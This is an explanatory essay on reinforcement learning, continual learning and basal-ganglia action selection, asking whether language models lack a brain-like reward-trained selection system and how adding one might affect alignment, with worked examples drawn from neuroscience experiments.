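# Reinforcement-learning action selection and self-directed continual learning: what language models lack and what adding it would do to alignment

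## What are language models said to lack?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products of this kind. Developers also connect such models to software that can run code, search the web or edit files, and a model at work in that way goes by the name of agent. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. It is a branch of computer science and also an account of how animals learn, and several researchers who come to language models from one side or the other think that something animals have is missing from them. Their claim has three parts:

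- Brains contain a system for action selection, which settles which of several competing actions or steps of thought goes ahead next, and reward keeps training that system throughout life.
- Current language models have no full equivalent that goes on learning under its own direction.
- Adding one would change a model's alignment, meaning the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers or users intend.

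One can accept some of these claims and reject others. The account of the brain could be right, and a language model could still reach the same competence by another route. The gap could also be real, but closing it could leave alignment unchanged if the model learned only things such as where to file reports.

Current models can do a great deal without the mechanism they are said to lack. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements beyond that length. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) describes agents that independently produce software that would take a person hours of complex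 reasoning. However, Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, wrote that the tasks behind METR's earlier results might in effect need little memory.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An RL agent acts in an environment, observes the state it is in and receives rewards. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the agent's task as working out from this experience how to accumulate as much reward as possible.

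The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a chess position, the policy might give a capture 60%, a retreat 30% and all other moves 10%. Learning changes these probabilities. The reward function is whatever computes the reward, such as a line of code that checks who won, a second neural network or a circuit in a brain. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* that the choice of reward is arbitrary. His examples were winning for a chess program, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and avoiding pain and gaining pleasure for animals in general.

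Reward often comes late. Patel's example was a start-up that pays its founder once, after ten years. A learner that waited for the payment would have almost nothing to learn from. RL systems therefore commonly use a value function, or critic, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In Sutton's chess illustration, taking an opponent's piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move that led to it.

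The reward prediction error is the size of that rise or fall. In temporal-difference learning, the method that Sutton is best known for, the formula is:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the estimated value of the situation the agent was in, and V(next) is the estimated value of the one that followed. The factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later reward count for less. The learner then multiplies the error by the learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

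Suppose V(now) is 0.5, and the agent makes its last move and receives a reward of 1. The episode is over, so V(next) is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Next time, the position one move earlier will lead to a position worth 0.55 instead of 0.5, so its own estimate will rise a little too. Over many games, the win raises the estimates of earlier and earlier positions that led to it.

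The same error can train the policy. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative error makes it less likely. Sutton's full design also has a component that represents the agent's present situation and another that predicts what each action will lead to. Patel objected that a new employee picks up a mass of detail about clients and colleagues, and that a single number seems to carry too little information to teach all of it. Sutton answered that the predictive component learns from everything the agent senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

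### How a language model learns

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that store its lasting skills and knowledge. During training, an algorithm measures how far the model's output fell short, computes which direction of change in each weight would have helped, and moves the weight slightly that way. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, partly because frequent updates are expensive and can make the model worse at things it already does well.

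Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. For example, training adjusts the weights slightly so that "Paris" becomes more probable after "the capital of France is". The text already exists, so a wrong guess has no consequences in the world. Sutton objects that a network trained this way learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel thinks this distinction is too sharp, because a network could hardly predict trillions of tokens of human writing without building some model of the world.

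Post-training covers the stages that follow, including training on example answers and RL from several kinds of reward. In RL from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and Rao (2025) describes how rewarding the outputs that lead to a correct answer brings out reasoning-like abilities. In the terms above, the network is a policy and its tokens are actions. Language models have therefore already had RL, but Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, criticise the kind they have had. With human feedback, they write, expert judgement replaced the value function that a machine would otherwise have had to learn, and the methods suited short episodes better than long streams of activity.

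Context is the text a model can read while it produces its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and its own working. It changes the model's behaviour immediately without changing its weights. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that more context changes the model's state, and that the model has already learned how to respond to a different state. If a user explains a firm's house style, the model will follow it for the rest of that conversation. The explanation is gone in the next conversation unless, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, the system wrote itself a note.

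### Continual, by reinforcement, self-directed

In June 2026, alignment researchers proposed a definition of continual learning that separates having the ability from being good at it. Under this definition, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, while people are using it. It is an effective one to the extent that the updates happen constantly, add useful knowledge and skill efficiently, and do not wipe out earlier abilities. Losing earlier abilities in this way is called catastrophic forgetting, as when new training in Portuguese ruins an assistant's Spanish. This differs from a lack of persistence, in which an assistant returns to its earlier state, for example by starting every morning with an empty context.

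The definition allows updates to be stored outside the weights, in notes, in the program around the model, or in tools the model has built. A very long context also counts for as long as the session lasts. By this standard, some language-model agents are already continual learners, though weak ones, and the claim that "language models cannot learn after release" is too strong.

Continual learning also doesn't have to involve reward or give the learner any choice. A laboratory that trains a model on checkable mathematics problems and then freezes it has used reinforcement, but the model stops learning at release and the staff chose the problems. A company that retrains its assistant every week on the latest product manuals has a continual learner that uses no reward. Javed's examples of models whose weights change after release are two from Cursor, a maker of programming software. As he understands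 it, Cursor gathers data from many users and then updates the model in one batch, so the company directs the learning.

Self-directed learning means that the system chooses what to practise, what to keep or how to judge success. Herd counts ChatGPT's memory as self-directed in a limited way, since the model can save a note without a direct request from the user. Saving a note involves no reward and doesn't change the model's weights. An animal that explores a garden, finds food and returns by a quicker path is learning continually, by reinforcement and under its own direction. Sutton and his allies say language models lack this combination.

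### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Silver, who worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton argue that an agent cannot discover a strategy that human experts undervalue if those experts judge its actions before the consequences are known. They propose agents that learn over months or years from rewards in the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. Their best example is AlphaProof, which started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for trial and error, but weaker evidence about ordinary work, because few jobs have a check as definite as a proving system's.

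Sutton made a broader argument to Patel: without a goal, there is no right thing to say, so a system has nothing to check itself against while it is being used. Patel pointed out that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that a real prediction leads to a change in the predictor when it fails, and a released model stays the same. Sutton's argument describes pretraining and released weights well, but not RL on mathematics, where a correct answer defines success. He granted that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, then distinguished working out the consequences of known rules from learning the consequences of actions in the physical world.

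This view rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent. On this hypothesis, training before release cannot cover the particular clients, habits and machines an agent will meet, so the agent has to learn about them as it meets them. Some learning after release does seem necessary, but it is less clear that the weights have to change. Silver and Sutton's own definition of RL allows adaptation "by any means", including adaptation in context. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else meets that definition for the length of a session. Sutton also has a stake in the question, since he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

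Patel agrees that human-level AI will need to learn on the job, but he sees no reason why a language model should be the wrong place to start, since imitation makes it right some of the time and RL can then build on those successes. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model does not. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A model may pick up a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still reach new insights in it. The essay nonetheless treats the gap as important, and finds that current models are weakest at using each thing they learn to help them learn the next.

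Seth Herd, who spent about 23 years on neural-network models of brain function before turning to alignment, reaches a similar diagnosis from brain science. He compares current language models to people with no memory for their own experiences and very little of the executive function used for planning and self-control. *Real AGI* divides human "continuous learning" into several parts, and a model could gain one of them and still lack the others. Herd matches working memory to the context window, habits and general knowledge to weight updates from experience, and memory for particular events to stores of text, which he considers a poor version. The nearest equivalent he gives for the brain's dopamine-based RL, which has a powerful critic, is RL from human or AI feedback during deployment.

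Those who want the missing parts added disagree about how this would affect alignment. Herd expects new beliefs to change how an agent applies its values, for better or worse. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts autonomously for long periods, but think that experience would also allow a badly chosen reward to be corrected. Rao names three neglected components, the tight integration of action with prediction, layered compositional structure and memory for events, and argues that they could make AI safer and easier to interpret.

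Steven Byrnes, who studies AI alignment through neuroscience, separates imitation from learning most strictly. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he writes that if someone did get a language model to learn continually, the learning would come from the code that assembles data and updates the weights in a loop, not from imitating people who learn. He leaves open whether such a system can work. In his picture of the brain, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises, one part learns from experience during the animal's lifetime, and another, mostly hardwired, supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape that learning.

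## How does the brain select actions?

The usual candidate for the brain's action-selection system is the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep below the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The claim that language models lack such a system depends on what these structures do. Neuroscientists agree that the basal ganglia strongly influence movement and that reward changes their connections, but disagree about whether the basal ganglia choose between actions or mainly set when and how vigorously an animal carries out a choice made elsewhere in the brain.

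*Basal Ganglia, Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, gives the standard account. The current situation activates several possible actions at once in the frontal cortex. The frontal cortex sends signals about these actions to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, which also receives signals from most of the rest of the cortex. Striatal neurons then act on the output nuclei (the internal segment of the globus pallidus and part of the substantia nigra). These nuclei act on the thalamus, which excites the cortex, and on movement centres in the brainstem.

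The output neurons fire constantly, even without any input, and inhibit their targets, so by default an action cannot start. Striatal neurons release an action by inhibiting the output neurons that block it, which lets the target neurons fire. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition.

Eye movements show the sequence most simply. When a monkey is about to look left, its frontal cortex is already exciting the neurons in the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure, that would turn the eyes left, but constant firing from the substantia nigra keeps them from firing. Neurons in the striatum then respond to conditions in which looking left is likely to bring a reward. Their firing makes the nigral neurons pause, so the collicular neurons fire in a burst and the eyes move. The pause would have no effect if the cortex were not already exciting the collicular neurons. *A Critic In Action?* (Weglage,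 2022) concludes from this arrangement that the basal ganglia direct activity that arises elsewhere in the brain and do not generate actions themselves.

The thalamus sends signals back to the frontal cortex, so the circuit forms a loop. Several loops run side by side, some for limb and eye movements and others for plans, expected rewards and the drawbacks of acting. Each loop narrows sharply between the striatum and the output nuclei. According to the *Basal ganglia* chapter of O'Reilly's current textbook, *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, a rat has about 2.8 million neurons in the striatum of each hemisphere but only about 30,000 in the output nuclei.

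### Go, NoGo and a brake

Two pathways with opposite effects lead from the striatum to the output nuclei. In the direct or "Go" pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the output neurons, which then stop inhibiting the thalamus. In the indirect or "NoGo" pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the output neurons. Without that inhibition, the output neurons fire more and inhibit the thalamus more strongly. O'Reilly's rule for remembering this is to count the inhibitory links. The direct pathway has two, which cancel out, and the indirect pathway has three, which leave the action suppressed.

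Experiments in mice support the distinction. In 2010 work described by LibreTexts, Kravitz and colleagues activated one type of striatal neuron at a time. Activating Go neurons released movement, while activating NoGo neurons suppressed it. In a follow-up, briefly stimulating Go neurons just after a movement made the mouse more likely to repeat that movement, and stimulating NoGo neurons made it less likely to do so. Hikida and colleagues instead blocked transmission along each pathway. Blocking the Go pathway made mice worse at learning to choose rewarded actions, but they could still learn to avoid punished ones. Blocking the NoGo pathway had the opposite effect.

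Dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into the striatum, excites Go neurons and inhibits NoGo neurons. It is also the teaching signal that changes these neurons' connections.

The hyperdirect pathway skips the striatum. Frontal cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output neurons over a wide area and so makes every action harder to release. *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* gives the example of someone who notices a spider while reaching for a cookie. The broad stop signal then races against the Go signal already under way. The subthalamic nucleus also becomes more active when the cortex favours several conflicting actions, which gives the striatum more time to choose between them.

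This three-pathway diagram omits some connections, such as the inhibition that some neurons in the external pallidum send back to the striatum. Through this feedback, the Go and NoGo signals can affect each other before they reach the output. O'Reilly's group built a simulation with this wiring and trained it to act when the likely reward outweighed the likely cost. It did so across a wide range of input strengths and was slowest when reward and cost were nearly equal, as people and animals commonly are in decision experiments.

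### Weighing three actions

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why it might help to keep Go and NoGo strengths separate. A hungry animal can eat from a familiar dish, search nearby, or cross open ground to a richer patch of food. Past experience has given each action a Go strength and a NoGo strength. Both are high for crossing open ground, because it has sometimes yielded a lot of food and sometimes gone badly.

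The score of an action is its weighted Go strength minus its weighted NoGo strength:

score = (Go weight × Go) − (NoGo weight × NoGo)

With both weights at 5, the familiar dish scores 5 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. Searching nearby gets 1.0 and crossing open ground gets 0.5. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. The three powers are 12.18, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 16.55, so the animal goes to the familiar dish with probability 12.18 / 16.55, or about 0.74.

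Modellers represent higher dopamine by raising the Go weight and lowering the NoGo weight, and lower dopamine by doing the opposite:

| Action | Go | NoGo | Equal weights (5 and 5) | Higher dopamine (7 and 3) | Lower dopamine (3 and 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dish | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Search nearby | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Cross open ground | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

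The familiar dish remains by far the most likely choice throughout, but higher dopamine makes the animal more likely to cross open ground than to search nearby, because its bad experiences on open ground now count for less. A brain that stored only the difference between Go and NoGo could not change the order this way. It would store 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three actions, and multiplying all three by the same positive number, however large or small, would not change their order.

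The pattern fits what LibreTexts reports about people. Roughly speaking, higher dopamine goes with riskier choices. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of the dopamine in their striatum, learn less well from good outcomes and better from bad ones, and medication that raises dopamine reverses this. But we can't tell from the calculation where in the brain the competition happens, because softmax summarises the result, and neurons in the striatum, cortex or brainstem could produce the same probabilities.

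### Selecting a step of thought

Some of the loops pass through prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, which doesn't control muscles directly. One of its jobs is working memory, which keeps a small amount of information active for a few seconds. Working memory must hold on to what matters while other things are happening, but it must also replace that information quickly when something new matters more.

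In a model that O'Reilly and Michael Frank published in 2006, the basal ganglia meet both demands with the gate they use for movement. A Go signal in a prefrontal loop lets new information in. Without that signal, the existing activity continues. For example, someone multiplying 14 by 6 in their head works out 10 × 6 and needs to store 60. They then work out 4 × 6 and need to store 24 without losing the 60, so one part of prefrontal cortex has to update while another holds steady. After adding the two, they can replace both with 84. In the model, each update is an action that reward can train, so a person would learn which results are worth storing in the same way they learn which movements are worth making. LibreTexts calls this "cognitive action selection" and also applies the term to choosing plans and strategies.

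O'Reilly's textbook describes a study in which Atallah and colleagues recorded from the lower and inner part of the striatum, a region linked to goals and value, while rats ran through a T-shaped maze. A click marked the start of each trial, and a second sound along the way signaled whether to turn left or right for food. Some neurons fired at the click and others fired shortly before or after the reward, but none responded to the second sound. O'Reilly interprets this to mean that the click triggers the selection of an entire plan ("listen, then turn that way"), so the rat doesn't need to select anything again when the second sound comes. This is plausible, but these neurons would also not have responded to the second sound if a different region handled the turn.

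An experiment that interferes with the circuit is more convincing. In *The organization of the basal ganglia*, Witten describes one that Bolkan, Stone and colleagues published in 2022. Mice ran down a virtual corridor with visual cues on both sides, and had to turn towards the side that had shown more cues. The researchers used light to inhibit either Go or NoGo neurons in the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in goal-directed behaviour. Inhibiting the two types had large, opposite effects on which way the mice turned. Inhibition had no effect when the mice were only running along a corridor, and little effect in tasks where they did not have to add up evidence gradually. In later recordings from the cortex, Witten's group found that inhibiting the two pathways shifted the neural representation of the accumulated evidence in opposite directions, but hardly changed the activity of neurons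 that represented the final choice.

So at least one loop contributes to reaching a decision as well as to moving. But counting flashes in a corridor is very different from mental arithmetic, and the idea that the same gate governs each step of a person's reasoning rests mostly on anatomy and models.

### Both pathways fire together

If the Go pathway starts movements and the NoGo pathway stops them, the first should be active when an animal moves and the second when it doesn't. For a long time researchers couldn't check this because they had no way to measure the two types of neuron separately in a freely moving animal. Cui, Jun and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent activation of striatal direct and indirect pathways during action initiation*, solved this by giving mice a protein that glows when neurons are active. In some mice only the Go neurons carried it, and in others only the NoGo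 neurons did. An optical fibre picked up the light while the mice performed a task for reward.

Both types became more active when the mice began an action, but not when the mice were still. Joint activity in one half of the brain came before movements towards the opposite side and predicted specific movements within the next half-second. Cui and colleagues concluded that their results challenged the classical view.

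The stimulation experiments still need explaining, however. Freeze and colleagues found that activating the Go pathway started locomotion and activating the NoGo pathway suppressed it. In *Direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia*, Wang, McClure and colleagues (2015) compared these results with Cui's and warned that activating a whole population of neurons with light overrides the selective input they normally get from the cortex. Even in Freeze's data, stimulating either pathway excited some output neurons and inhibited others. Witten adds that few studies report inhibition producing the opposite effects that the classical view predicts. Her group's results suggest that those effects may appear only when the animal is doing something that the inhibited region contributes to.

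Jonathan Mink had proposed a possible reconciliation in 1996. He suggested that when an animal reaches for food, Go neurons release the reach while NoGo neurons suppress competing movements, so both have to fire together. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* instead proposes that single nerve endings from the cortex contact both types of neuron. Signals about one action would then always activate both its Go and its NoGo neurons, and the balance between them would reflect the reasons for and against that action. In the worked example above, every action likewise has some Go and some NoGo activity.

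More detailed recordings suggest that the relationship between the Go and NoGo pathways changes, rather than being simply opposition or partnership. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* reviews a study of mice that learned to press a lever four times at increasing speed. Neurons of both types marked the start and end of the sequence, but between those points some Go neurons stayed active while the activity of some NoGo neurons fell below its usual level. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* reports that the Go pathway affected mice's choices in proportion to its activity, whereas the NoGo pathway's effect followed an inverted U and depended on its inputs and the state of the network. If this is right, subtracting NoGo from Go is only an approximation.

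### Choice, urgency and vigour

Paul Cisek and David Thura have questioned whether the basal ganglia select actions at all. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022), Thura, Cabana and colleagues trained two monkeys on a task in which 15 tokens jumped, one every fifth of a second, from a central circle to one of two targets. The monkey had to reach for the target that would end up with the most tokens. It could wait until it was sure or guess early. If it guessed early, the remaining tokens jumped faster and the trial ended sooner. In some blocks of trials, an early guess saved much more time than in others.

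This design separates evidence from urgency, which usually go together. Evidence is how strongly the tokens so far favour one target, and during a trial it can rise, fall or shift to the other target. Urgency is the pressure to decide, and it grows with time whichever target the evidence favours. In the model that Thura and colleagues started from, the animal commits when evidence multiplied by urgency reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, evidence of 0.4 would not be enough at an urgency of 1, but it would be once urgency had risen to 2.

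The team recorded 736 neurons in three areas of cortex and in the two segments of the globus pallidus, and looked for the main patterns in their combined activity. In prefrontal cortex, activity followed the evidence and hardly changed with elapsed time. In the pallidum, activity followed urgency and was unrelated to the evidence until around the moment the monkey committed to a reach, when it began to differ between left and right. Thura and colleagues suggest that prefrontal cortex supplies the evidence, the basal ganglia supply the urgency, and the two combine in the motor areas of the cortex, where the reaches compete.

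Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, had already proposed that one urgency signal affects both how soon an animal commits and how vigorously it then moves. Dudman and Krakauer, in *The basal ganglia*, also treat vigour, meaning the speed, size and frequency of movements, as something the basal ganglia largely determine. In a preprint, *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) tested the output directly in reaching animals. If movement only required output neurons to fall silent, their activity should drop during a reach, but overall it rose. An artificial 12.5-millisecond burst of output made the reach faster and changed its path without changing the order of its parts. A pause of the same length was enough to abort the movement, which is hard to reconcile with a gate that opens when the output pauses.

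These results are strong evidence against the basal ganglia being a simple gate, but weaker evidence against their having any role in choice. Thura's team recorded only 107 pallidal neurons, though their findings held when they reduced the samples from every region to the same small size. Recordings also cannot rule out that other parts of the basal ganglia use the evidence. *The basal ganglia’s contributions to perceptual decision-making* (Ding and Gold, 2013) reviews findings that support such a role, and the mice in Bolkan and Stone's experiment changed their decisions when the researchers inhibited part of the striatum. The two sets of experiments differ in species, brain region and task, so both sets of results could be correct for the circuits studied.

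### What happens after a skill is learned

The role of the basal ganglia also seems to change with practice. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, trained rats on a lever-pressing task until each had developed its own highly regular movement pattern. They then silenced one of the two main inputs to the movement-related part of the striatum. Rats needed the input from motor cortex to learn the skill, but silencing it afterwards made no difference. Silencing the input from the thalamus destroyed the learned pattern. The rats went back to pressing the lever as rats ordinarily do and could not relearn the task.

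These animals could still move and press a lever, but they lost the particular way of pressing that they had learned in training. This suggests that the circuit does more than set the speed of movements specified elsewhere. Lesions of the same region also affect speed. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats with such lesions took longer than healthy rats to complete a learned series of five nose-pokes.

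In *Striatal ensembles continuously represent animals kinematics and limb movement dynamics*, Rueda-Orozco and Robbe (2013) recorded striatal neurons in rats that had practised on a treadmill every day for at least two months, until they followed a fixed running routine. The neurons fired one after another throughout the routine, many of them in step with the limbs. This suggests that the striatum does more than select the routine, since selection would be over once the rat was running. However, these recordings show that striatal activity matches movement, not how far the striatum controls it.

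Other evidence suggests that the brain can make practised choices without the basal ganglia. In *A Computational Model of Dual Competition*, Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2019) modelled two competitions, one in the basal ganglia that depends on reward and one in the cortex that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The second gradually learns from the first. In line with the model, when the team blocked the output of monkeys' basal ganglia, the monkeys could still choose well between options whose value they already knew, but not between new ones. The model also predicted that a monkey choosing at random during the block would keep learning in the striatum, even though its choices didn't show it, and tests on monkeys confirmed this.

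This may explain an awkward result discussed in O'Reilly's textbook. Schwab and colleagues recorded from the basal ganglia output and the connected part of the thalamus at the same time while monkeys made reaches. The output should have paused first and released the thalamus, but the two usually rose and fell together, and the output tended to change later. The monkeys had practised these reaches extensively, and O'Reilly expects the basal ganglia to influence the thalamus mostly while a movement is new. The results from Ölveczky's rats are consistent with this if the rats' skill depended on the connections from the basal ganglia to the brainstem, which can support fine movement even in animals without a cortex.

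### Late and graded selection

O'Reilly no longer thinks the basal ganglia select a single winning action, at least for movement. Walking or reaching involves many muscles at once, each contracting by a different amount, and a system that released one action and blocked the rest would control them poorly. In his account, Go and NoGo neurons contribute something like votes for and against each component of a movement. The output nuclei pass on the balance for many components in parallel, and circuits in the midbrain and spinal cord determine what the body does. Even 10,000 output neurons would be plenty for this, since a human body has only about 600 muscles.

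Recordings from the output nuclei support him. Barter and colleagues found neurons in mice whose firing rate rose and fell smoothly with the position of the head, whereas an on-off gate would have produced two levels. Weglage's recordings in the mouse striatum also showed activity that changed continuously with the animal's situation, without separate steps for choosing and evaluating. Lesion evidence fits too, because damage to the basal ganglia often disturbs the control of a movement in progress but not its start, which is odd if their main job is to start it. O'Reilly suggests that patients with Parkinson's disease struggle to begin moving because their circuit is actively unbalanced towards NoGo, while a lesion removes the circuit's influence altogether.

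However, an experiment by Markowitz and colleagues shows why "selection" is still a reasonable word for part of this. They inactivated the dorsolateral striatum, the region most closely tied to movement, in freely moving mice. Each action looked almost the same as before, but the overall pattern of actions changed, and the mice became worse at altering their behaviour to avoid an unpleasant smell. Vigour alone doesn't explain that result. The basal ganglia seem to change which actions an animal performs by adding a reward-trained bias to a competition that also involves the cortex and the brainstem. O'Reilly thinks they may still make something closer to a single, discrete choice in the regions concerned with goals. A comparison with language models should therefore look for a bias of this kind that experience keeps adjusting, and need not look for a separate component that picks one winner.

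## How does the brain learn from reward while acting?

Reward can change the synapses, or connections, through which cortical neurons excite striatal neurons, and this adjusts the bias that the basal ganglia add to an animal's choices. But reward usually comes late. If a rat presses a lever and food arrives two seconds later, many other synapses have been active in the meantime. Working out which synapses helped produce the reward is the credit assignment problem.

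### Three factors at one synapse

The leading answer is a three-factor rule, in which a synapse changes when its cortical input is active, the striatal neuron fires at nearly the same time, and dopamine then rises or falls. *The credit assignment problem in cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic networks* (Rubin, Vich and colleagues, 2021) reviews how this can work when the dopamine change comes after a delay. When the cortical and striatal neurons fire within about a tenth of a second of each other, they leave a temporary chemical mark on the synapse, called an eligibility trace. The trace lasts for some seconds, and dopamine changes only the synapses that still have one.

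In its simplest form, the rule is:

change in a Go synapse = learning rate × trace × dopamine signal

change in a NoGo synapse = −(learning rate × trace × dopamine signal)

The dopamine signal is positive when dopamine rises above its usual level and negative when it falls below. Suppose the trace has faded from 1 to 0.5 when the food arrives, the dopamine signal is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1. The Go synapse then gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the NoGo synapse loses 0.04, so the rat becomes more likely to press again. A dip in dopamine would do the opposite. The two synapses change in opposite directions because most Go neurons carry one type of dopamine receptor (D1) and most NoGo neurons carry another (D2). Rubin's team warn that neuroscientists have not settled this, and that the effect may vary between parts of the striatum.

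Theorists proposed eligibility traces before experimenters found evidence for them. Even with traces, the rule failed when Rubin and colleagues put it into a model of the whole circuit. The striatum evaluates several actions at once, the loop through the thalamus and cortex selects one, and dopamine arrives only later, so synapses for the rejected actions can carry traces too. The team's solution uses the observation that neurons representing the chosen action stay active after the choice. With this sustained activity added, their simulated network learned to pick the best target and relearned when the rewards changed. The simulation shows that this solution can work, though the brain might solve the problem another way.

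### An actor and a critic

The rule does not specify what the dopamine signal measures. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*, a modelling paper, notes that its plasticity rules fit more than one answer. If the signal measured the size of the reward, the simplest candidate, a familiar reward would keep strengthening the same synapses indefinitely, and a missing reward would change nothing because its size is zero. A reward prediction error avoids both problems because it shrinks as the animal comes to expect the reward and turns negative when the reward does not arrive.

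In an actor–critic system, this error trains both the critic and the policy (the actor). Neuroscientists commonly place the actor in the dorsal (upper) striatum and the critic in the ventral (lower) striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain compare the critic's estimate with what happens and send the error to both. In a 2004 brain-scanning study, O'Doherty and colleagues found some support for this division. Activity in the ventral striatum followed prediction errors whether or not people had to choose an action, while activity in the dorsal striatum did so mainly when they had to choose.

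Suppose a tone always comes before a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The animal starts with no expectation. After each pairing, the critic adds 0.2 times the error to its expectation. On the fourth trial, the experimenter plays the tone and withholds the reward:

| Trial | Expectation after the tone | Reward | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
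| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 | 0.39 |

The tone produces an error too. If it comes at an unpredictable moment, then on the fourth trial the animal goes from expecting almost nothing to expecting 0.49, a positive error of about 0.49. With more training, the error at the reward approaches 0 and the error at the tone approaches 1, so the response moves from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it.

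### Recordings and a causal test

Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported this pattern in monkeys in 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) says that 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons showed it. These neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared, fired at the same rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward was missing. Later experiments found similar responses in other species and tasks.

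Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes the learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s. If a rat has already learned that a sound predicts food and an experimenter then adds a light, the rat learns little about the light, even though food always follows it. Prediction errors explain this because the sound already fully predicts the food, so there is no error from which to learn about the light.

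The team trained rats for 14 or 15 sessions to expect sugar water during a sound. For the next four days they presented the sound together with a flashing light, and whenever a rat collected its sugar water, they switched on its dopamine neurons for one second through an optical fibre. These neurons would normally stay quiet at that moment. A day later the team showed the light alone. The rats went to the sugar port more than rats whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for the stimulation, and more than rats that had been stimulated between trials. The difference was clear the first time the light was presented but fell just short of statistical significance over all three presentations.

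The same stimulation also counteracted a negative error. When water or nothing replaced the sugar water, rats usually stopped responding to the sound. Stimulation when the reward was due slowed this decline, and some of the effect remained the next day without stimulation. Dopamine did not seem to work by making the sugar water itself more attractive. When Steinberg's team paired stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours, the rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

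This is strong evidence that a well-timed burst of dopamine is enough to cause learning, but weaker evidence about what the rats learned. They may have come to value the light itself or learned that sugar water follows the light.

### More than one estimate

An animal can learn only the average reward from a single error signal of the kind in the table. Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons learn about the whole range of possible rewards, because some of them respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an estimate that rises at a rate of 0.3 after good surprises and falls at a rate of 0.1 after bad ones settles at 0.75, where the rises and falls balance. An estimate with the two rates swapped settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 then produces a negative error for the first estimate and a positive error for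 the second.

They found this kind of spread in recordings from mice given drops of liquid in seven unpredictable sizes. Each neuron had its own reversal point, the drop size at which its response changed from a decrease to an increase. Neurons with high reversal points also tended to respond more strongly to good surprises, as the theory predicts. The team could use these differences to roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received. The result extends the prediction-error account without contradicting it, since each neuron still compares a reward with an expectation.

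### Errors about events that carry no reward

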